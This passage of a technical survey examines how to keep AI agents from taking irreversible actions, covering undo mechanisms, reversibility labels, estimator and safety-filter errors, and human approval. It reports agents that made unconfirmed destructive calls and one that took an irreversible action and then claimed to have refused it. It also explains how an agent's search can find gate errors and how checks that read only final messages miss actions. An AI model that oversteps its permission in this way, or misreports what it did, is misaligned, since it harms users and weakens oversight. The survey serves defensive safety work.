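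STRATUS (Kang et al.) applies a similar idea to agents that repair faults in cloud systems. It groups repairs into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each, while a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. At the end of a transaction, the changes either stay or are reverted by the undo agent, depending on a score for the fault's severity. STRATUS aims to ensure that no transaction leaves the system worse than before, but this covers only what the score measures. If an agent deletes an unused backup while repairing a server, the score may fall, in which case the deletion will stay.

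*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, lists this rule among the mechanisms that make agents reliable. According to the survey, the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and only one study of agent applications reports on real use.

An agent may also have to undo steps because the user changes their mind. Suppose an agent is organising an event and has already sent the invitations when the user moves the date. Zhai and colleagues have the agent look for its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it, cuts its context back to the same point, and makes a new plan from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as when the agent started over, with 14.6 times fewer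 wasted steps.

The tools in these runs were simulated and already labeled with their classes, so the experiment tested the algorithm but not the labels. The published algorithm also undoes steps from earliest to latest, whereas a saga starts with the latest. The order matters when steps depend on each other. If an agent has created a folder and then a file inside it, many systems won't delete the folder until the file is gone.

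Classes and inverse searches block calls in advance, so they sometimes stop work the user wanted. Compensation lets the work continue, but the harm can happen first, and the compensating action may no longer be available when the agent needs it. The methods could complement each other. For instance, a gate could check that a booking can be cancelled before the agent makes it, and a saga could cancel it later if necessary. Waghmare and Sufi suggest combining their classes with POLAR but do not test the combination.

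### Can the model itself foresee the effect?

All these mechanisms depend on descriptions that somebody has to write and keep up to date. A language model that could predict the effect of a call would make much of that work unnecessary, but there is little evidence that models can do this reliably. In the review of the registry, for example, an AI recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it had missed an option that saves the results to a file.

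Models may also recognise a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then said they had refused to take it. A monitor that reads only an agent's final message would miss the action.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to train small models to be cautious. In their simulated office, each tool is labeled as computing, reading, writing, or destructive. Destructive tools include those that send email or spend money. The model must get the user's confirmation before any destructive call, and a program checks this by replaying the calls. Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks before training, and none after training on such tasks.

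The models were then tested in an online shop whose tools they had never seen. The table shows the results for several versions of the same model on 547 tasks.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7 | 74% |
| Trained on office tasks and unfiltered public data | 37 | 79% |
| The same, with filtered public data | 24 | 83% |
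| Filtered data, with effects shown in the tool descriptions | 19 | 84% |
| Filtered data, plus practice in declining when no offered tool fits | 64 | 74% |

Training that almost eliminated violations with familiar tools made the model less careful with unfamiliar ones. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. Telling the model each tool's effect reduced violations from 24 to 19, but this drop could be due to chance. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls rising from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39 after training. However, those models had completed few of the shop tasks before training, so they had less opportunity to do damage.

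These experiments measure whether a model asks first, not whether it can predict what a call will do. The largest model has about 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. A direct test would have a model predict, before each call, whether a given recovery routine could restore the earlier state. The tester would then run the routine on a disposable copy to check the prediction. With enough trials, the tester could estimate how often the model wrongly predicts that recovery will work and how often it wrongly predicts that recovery will fail.

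Another approach is to simulate the tools with a language model, as in ToolEmu, which both Kang and colleagues and Kovalenko and Redchych discuss. Developers can then observe risky actions without consequences. The simulation can show whether an agent would send a certain email, but how accurately it shows the result of trying to recall that email depends on how much information the simulating model has about the real mail system.

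### What no undo can restore

An agent can delete a message that it posted in a public channel, but the people who have read it still know what it said. Deleting the message appears to restore the earlier state completely if the state includes only the channel's contents, but no tool can restore that state if it includes what people know.

Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every action meant to send content to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message. They treat incidental notifications differently. If changing a calendar entry automatically sends an email to the guests, the class depends only on whether the agent can restore the entry. This convention keeps the gate from stopping every small change, but an action labeled R1 may still have revealed information to someone. In the review of the registry, disagreement came partly from different views on what outsiders might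 see. The registry had placed 34 of the sampled tools in R4, while the reviewer placed 65 there.

Whether sending a message is reversible depends as much on its content as on the tool that sends it. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can compensate by changing it, provided that nobody has used it in the meantime. No comparable compensation is possible if the agent leaks a patient's diagnosis. Both leaks may go through the same email tool, so a label for that tool has to reflect the worse case.

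Lost time also can't be recovered. Railway restored PocketOS's data, but the company still lost 30 hours of service. Some payments can't be reversed once they settle, and a person who has acted on a false message can't always undo what they did.

The best protection against such effects is to delay them. Zhai and colleagues recommend that developers move irreversible steps to the end of a task and design tools that are reversible by default. Railway's 48-hour window does this for deletions. A mail program can do the same by holding each message for a few minutes before sending it. Cancelling a held message is an exact undo because no outsider has read it yet. The delay only helps if the agent lacks permission to shorten it and somebody notices the mistake in time.

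## How errors add up when an agent acts on the estimates

Testers usually measure an estimator's error rate on a fixed set of actions. A deployed agent chooses its own actions based on the reward it expects. It also takes thousands of actions, in combinations that nobody tested, while the available backups and permissions change. An estimator that is right 99 percent of the time can therefore work poorly as a penalty or gate.

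### Searching among the errors

Suppose an agent needs disk space and could get it by permanently deleting any one of 100 folders. A gate blocks every action that the estimator marks as irreversible, but the estimator has a 1 percent chance of wrongly clearing each deletion, independently of the others. The chance that at least one deletion passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An agent that checks the folders one after another will find one wrongly cleared for deletion in almost two out of three cases. It will delete that folder only if it expects more reward from doing so than from the safe options, but irreversible shortcuts often have the higher expected reward.

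A penalty has the same weakness. If all 100 actions have a true reachability of 0.5 and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average. The penalty therefore favours an action whose reachability is overestimated by about 0.25 on average, even though the errors average zero over all 100 actions.

Correlated errors make the agent less likely to find any false clearance, but the harm can be greater when it does. Suppose the estimator has a 1 percent chance of wrongly assuming that every folder has a backup, and makes no other mistakes. The agent then finds a false clearance 1 percent of the time, but when it does, all 100 folders are wrongly cleared, and a thousand companies that use the same estimator may be exposed to the same error. If the folders instead fall into ten independent groups of ten, each with a 1 percent chance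 of a shared error, the chance of at least one false clearance is 9.6 percent.

When two estimators must both clear an action, correlation between their errors only weakens the check. If each wrongly clears 1 percent of irreversible actions and their errors are independent, both will wrongly clear the same action once in 10,000 times. Over 100 irreversible actions, this reduces the chance of at least one being cleared from 63 percent to 1 percent. If both estimators learned from the same recordings and make the same mistakes, the second adds no protection.

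### Evidence from ordinary training

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the effect of selection in safety critics. These networks predict the total future cost Q_C of an action, where cost counts events such as driving into a hazard. When an agent exceeds its cost limit, training pushes it towards actions with a low predicted cost. If each prediction contains noise ε_a that averages zero, then

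$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \big(Q_C(s,a)+\varepsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

so the lowest prediction is too low on average. Gao and colleagues compared the predictions of two standard methods with the actual costs over 1,000 episodes, and the predictions were consistently too low. Nobody had trained these agents to attack the critic.

Their remedy stores recent unsafe states and raises the predicted cost of similar ones. This correction brought the bias close to zero and reduced violations without much loss of reward. Adding a fixed amount to every prediction worked worse, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Like other learned estimators, though, their method needs examples of unsafe states before it can work.

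The same problem affects world models, networks that predict what will happen next so that an agent can plan without acting. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a model's ranking of policies differs at all from their real-world ranking, any sufficiently rich set of policies contains two that the model puts in the wrong order, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good.

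The theorem doesn't show that an agent will find such a pair, and a small reversal may not matter. The paper therefore also limits the size of the reversals. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the planning horizon, and let δ be the largest amount of probability that the model assigns to wrong outcomes for any action. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, solving the paper's formula for the size of the reversal gives

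$$\varepsilon = \frac{h(h-1)}{1/\delta + h - 1}$$

If one policy is really worse than another by more than ε, the model's estimates can't put it ahead by more than ε. When δ is 0.001, ε is 0.09 points out of a possible 10 for a horizon of 10 steps, and 9 points out of a possible 100 for a horizon of 100 steps.

Agents don't always exploit these errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planner that adjusts its actions to raise the predicted reward. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the predicted and actual returns differed little, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. A reversibility estimator has less of this protection, because the way back may be long and replanning doesn't help after an irreversible step.

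### Many chances over a long run

Let q be the share of an agent's calls that are irreversible, and p the share of those that the estimator wrongly clears. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one irreversible call gets through in n calls is

$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

If a fraction q of an agent's calls are irreversible and the estimator wrongly clears a fraction p of those, with both at 1 percent, the chance of at least one wrongly cleared irreversible action is 9.5 percent after 1,000 calls, 63 percent after 10,000 and 99.3 percent after 50,000. Even if the errors are not independent, the chance after n calls is at most npq. Keeping it below 1 percent over 10,000 calls, with q still at 1 percent, requires an estimator that wrongly clears only about one in 10,000 irreversible actions.

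In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested filters on a ball that had to cross a small simulated maze. They set each filter to accept about 2 percent of the pushes that would make the ball hit a wall or a block. Each run lasted at most 60 actions. With the best filter, about 7 percent of 150 runs still ended in a collision, compared with 48 percent without a filter.

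Losses can accumulate even if every estimate is correct. An agent can return to its starting state x₀ by undoing its actions one at a time, so

$$R(x_n;x_0) \ge \prod_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i;x_{i-1})$$

A gate that requires a reachability of 0.95 for each action guarantees a reachability of only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, after 20 actions. The true value may be higher, for instance if one backup restores everything at once, but the individual checks don't establish that.

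### Two deletions that are only reversible separately

An agent can restore a deleted file as long as a backup exists, and it can replace a deleted backup as long as the file exists. If it deletes both, it has no copy from which to restore either.

An exact check in the current state would catch the mistake, because once the file is gone, deleting the backup cannot be undone. If every action is certain to be reversible from the state in which the agent takes it, every factor in the product above is 1 (without discounting) and the whole run is reversible. Action-by-action checks fail when they evaluate an action in the wrong state. A fixed label for the deletion tool does not account for what the agent deleted earlier. A gate that approves several calls together may check each one as if the others would not run. If two agents work in parallel, one may delete the file just after the other has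 confirmed that it exists.

Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass a check at every step and still break a safety rule over a long run. To check a rule about whole sequences, a program combines its model of the environment with an automaton, which tracks the relevant history. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. With 40 possible deletions, for example, there are 780 pairs but about 1.1 trillion combinations of any size.

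A method that takes less computation is to keep a list of what each undo the agent may still need depends on. Before the agent deletes a backup, the program checks whether any undo on the list needs it. Over 40 actions, comparing each new action with all earlier ones takes only 780 comparisons. But if an undo could use either of two backups, the list has to record that the agent may delete either one but not both. The method fails if someone leaves out a dependency, such as the key that decrypts the backup. With several agents, the program has to lock the backup while it checks, so the other agents have to wait.

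### When the way back closes

Railway allows 48 hours to restore a deleted volume, after which the loss becomes permanent without any further action. A gate that runs only when the agent proposes an action will not be triggered by that deadline.

A 48-hour recovery window helps more when people notice mistakes quickly. If the time to notice follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one day, people will notice 86 percent of mistakes within 48 hours. With a mean of four days, they will notice only 39 percent. Restoring also takes time. If an agent deletes 20 volumes at once and the only tool for restoring them takes six hours per volume, the owner can save only eight, even though each deletion was reversible on its own.

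Recovery can also become impossible without a fixed deadline, such as when an access token expires, the only administrator who knows the procedure leaves, or an update removes the restore function. The agent may cause this itself, for example by revoking permissions that look unused. The ledger therefore needs to include the deadline for each undo when it is known, and the program has to repeat its checks while the agent is idle. Planning ahead with deadlines takes more computation. If ten deletions can each have between 0 and 48 whole hours left, there are 49¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, combinations.

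Estimates can also go out of date. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a promising shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has not seen the forklifts that use it. A low error rate in the corridor does not show that the model's predictions about the shortcut are accurate.

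### What a clean test can establish

If a tester runs n independent trials and finds no false clearance, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate p is the rate at which such a clean record would still occur one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Establishing a limit of one in 10,000 on the false clearance rate, as the long run above required, takes about 30,000 trials with no false clearances, or about 47,000 with one.

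Each trial has to use an action that really is irreversible. If 1 percent of the agent's proposals are irreversible, the tester has to collect about 3 million proposals to get 30,000 trials. The trials also have to come from the deployment distribution, with the agent searching for actions that the gate permits. Thirty thousand random deletions don't show how the gate performs on the deletions an agent would select, and 30,000 variations on ten scenarios are not independent. Retraining the agent changes the distribution, so the test has to start again.

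Testers can also treat a complete run as one trial. If 300 independent runs contain no irreversible loss, the upper limit on the rate of such loss is 1 percent per run. This limit includes the effects of search and combined actions, and also of expiry if the tester waits until the undo windows have closed.

Mootz and colleagues use conformal calibration, which sets a filter's threshold from its scores on labelled hazards. For the filter to accept at most a share δ of hazards, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 labelled hazards, or 9,999 if δ is one in 10,000. This is fewer than 30,000 because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. With 9,999 hazards, about one calibration set in 20 produces a filter whose true acceptance rate for hazards is above 3 in 10,000. The guarantee also covers only hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from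 random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave actions chosen by a planner to future work.

An average error rate can also hide a dangerous group of cases. One of the filters accepted 1.8 percent of all hazards but 15.3 percent of those caused by the block. It relied on features that a world model had learned for planning, and these contained almost no information about the block's position. A planner whose best route ran past the block would therefore meet a much higher error rate than the average.

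### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different starting values. If their predictions disagree, a program can treat the situation as unfamiliar and block the action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows why this is useful. The paper's world model was trained without any examples of a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area, and it predicted that a car there would jump out to a safe place.

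Seo and colleagues then tested filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41 percent of runs without a filter, 30 percent with an ordinary learned filter and 20 percent with an ensemble. But the ensemble intervened 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary filter, and left 8 percent of runs unfinished, up from 1 percent. Another version, which didn't separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, reduced failures to 18 percent but left 28 percent of runs unfinished.

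Disagreement between the networks reveals only errors they don't share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) sent a simulated car onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a widely used type of world model. In long imagined runs, the predictions tended to drift back towards situations like those in the training data. The networks' predictions then agreed again, although the imagined state no longer matched the real one, and the predicted rewards could be too high. In a reversibility estimator, a broken vase might become whole again in the predictions because most vases in the training data were whole.

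Pessimistic estimates subtract a safety margin from the predicted reachability or add one to the predicted cost. In the experiments from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), agents stayed within their safety limits more reliably as the margin grew. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) derives the margin from an ensemble of cost critics, which leaves fewer permitted policies.

The margin has to grow as the agent searches through more actions. If errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of 2.3 standard deviations gives a 1 percent chance of approving an action that falls just short of the required reachability. To keep the chance of approving any of 100 such actions at 1 percent, the margin has to be 3.7 standard deviations.

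Such caution causes many false alarms. The table shows the share of safe actions that two filters refused in the maze experiment. One filter uses the world model's planning features, and the other uses a separate network trained only on safety labels.

| Target share of hazards accepted | Safe actions refused, planning features | Safe actions refused, separate safety network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
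| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

At the 2 percent target, the ball reached 72 percent of reachable goals with the separate network, the same as without a filter, but only 39 percent with the planning features. Better information about danger therefore let the filter be cautious with considerably fewer missed goals. Even so, the separate network refused more than a quarter of safe actions at the strictest setting, and that setting still allowed 20 times as many false clearances as the target of one in 10,000.

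### Less search, new data and human approval

An agent that considers fewer actions has fewer errors to find. With 10 folders instead of 100, the chance of a false clearance falls from 63 to 10 percent. The planner in the maze experiment proposed one action, and the ball braked if the filter refused it. The planner didn't search for actions that the filter would accept. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that considers only actions close to those of the robot's usual policy. This restriction reduced the exploitation of model errors but didn't eliminate it, and it may cause the planner to miss a good solution further from that policy.

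Periodic re-estimation can correct an estimator that has become wrong. Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the robot's cameras show a moment later. When the errors grow, their filter covers a wider range of possible states and uses the worst one. In one test, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin using outdated images. The filter prevented about twice as many failures as the next best method. In simulation, more runs remained unfinished when the model was wrong.

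Their guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the range that the filter considers, not how often the robot fails. With the settings from their simulated arm, the limit is 47 percent of the first 100 steps. Like the penalty weight in CCO, the filter adapts only after an error, which is too late if the error has led an agent to delete the only copy of a file.

New data can correct errors in the model itself. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, collected data where they expected errors and adapted a model to new environments with as few as 50 real recordings. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, used labels marking which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. A program supplied these labels, but the method is meant to use labels from people.

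With 1,600 labels, single-step prediction accuracy in 10 × 10 mazes rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. If errors were independent, the chance of 20 correct predictions in a row would rise from 7 to 57 percent, which is still far too low for a gate. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also use disagreement within an ensemble of networks to decide where to ask for labels, and this method may miss errors that all the networks share.

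If human approval covers only the actions that the gate flags, reviewers never see a false clearance, which is an irreversible action that the gate has marked as reversible. They mostly see false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a task with 500 harmless calls would produce five requests on average, and 99.3 percent of such tasks would produce at least one. Reviewing every call would include the false clearances, but 10,000 calls at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours.

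It takes less work to require approval for a few kinds of action regardless of the estimate, such as deleting a backup or removing someone's permission to restore data. People can also audit a random sample of the actions that the gate has cleared. If they find no irreversible action among 3,000, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of irreversible actions among those cleared is 0.1 percent. Approvals also need to expire, because a deletion that was safe to approve may become irreversible if someone later removes the backup.
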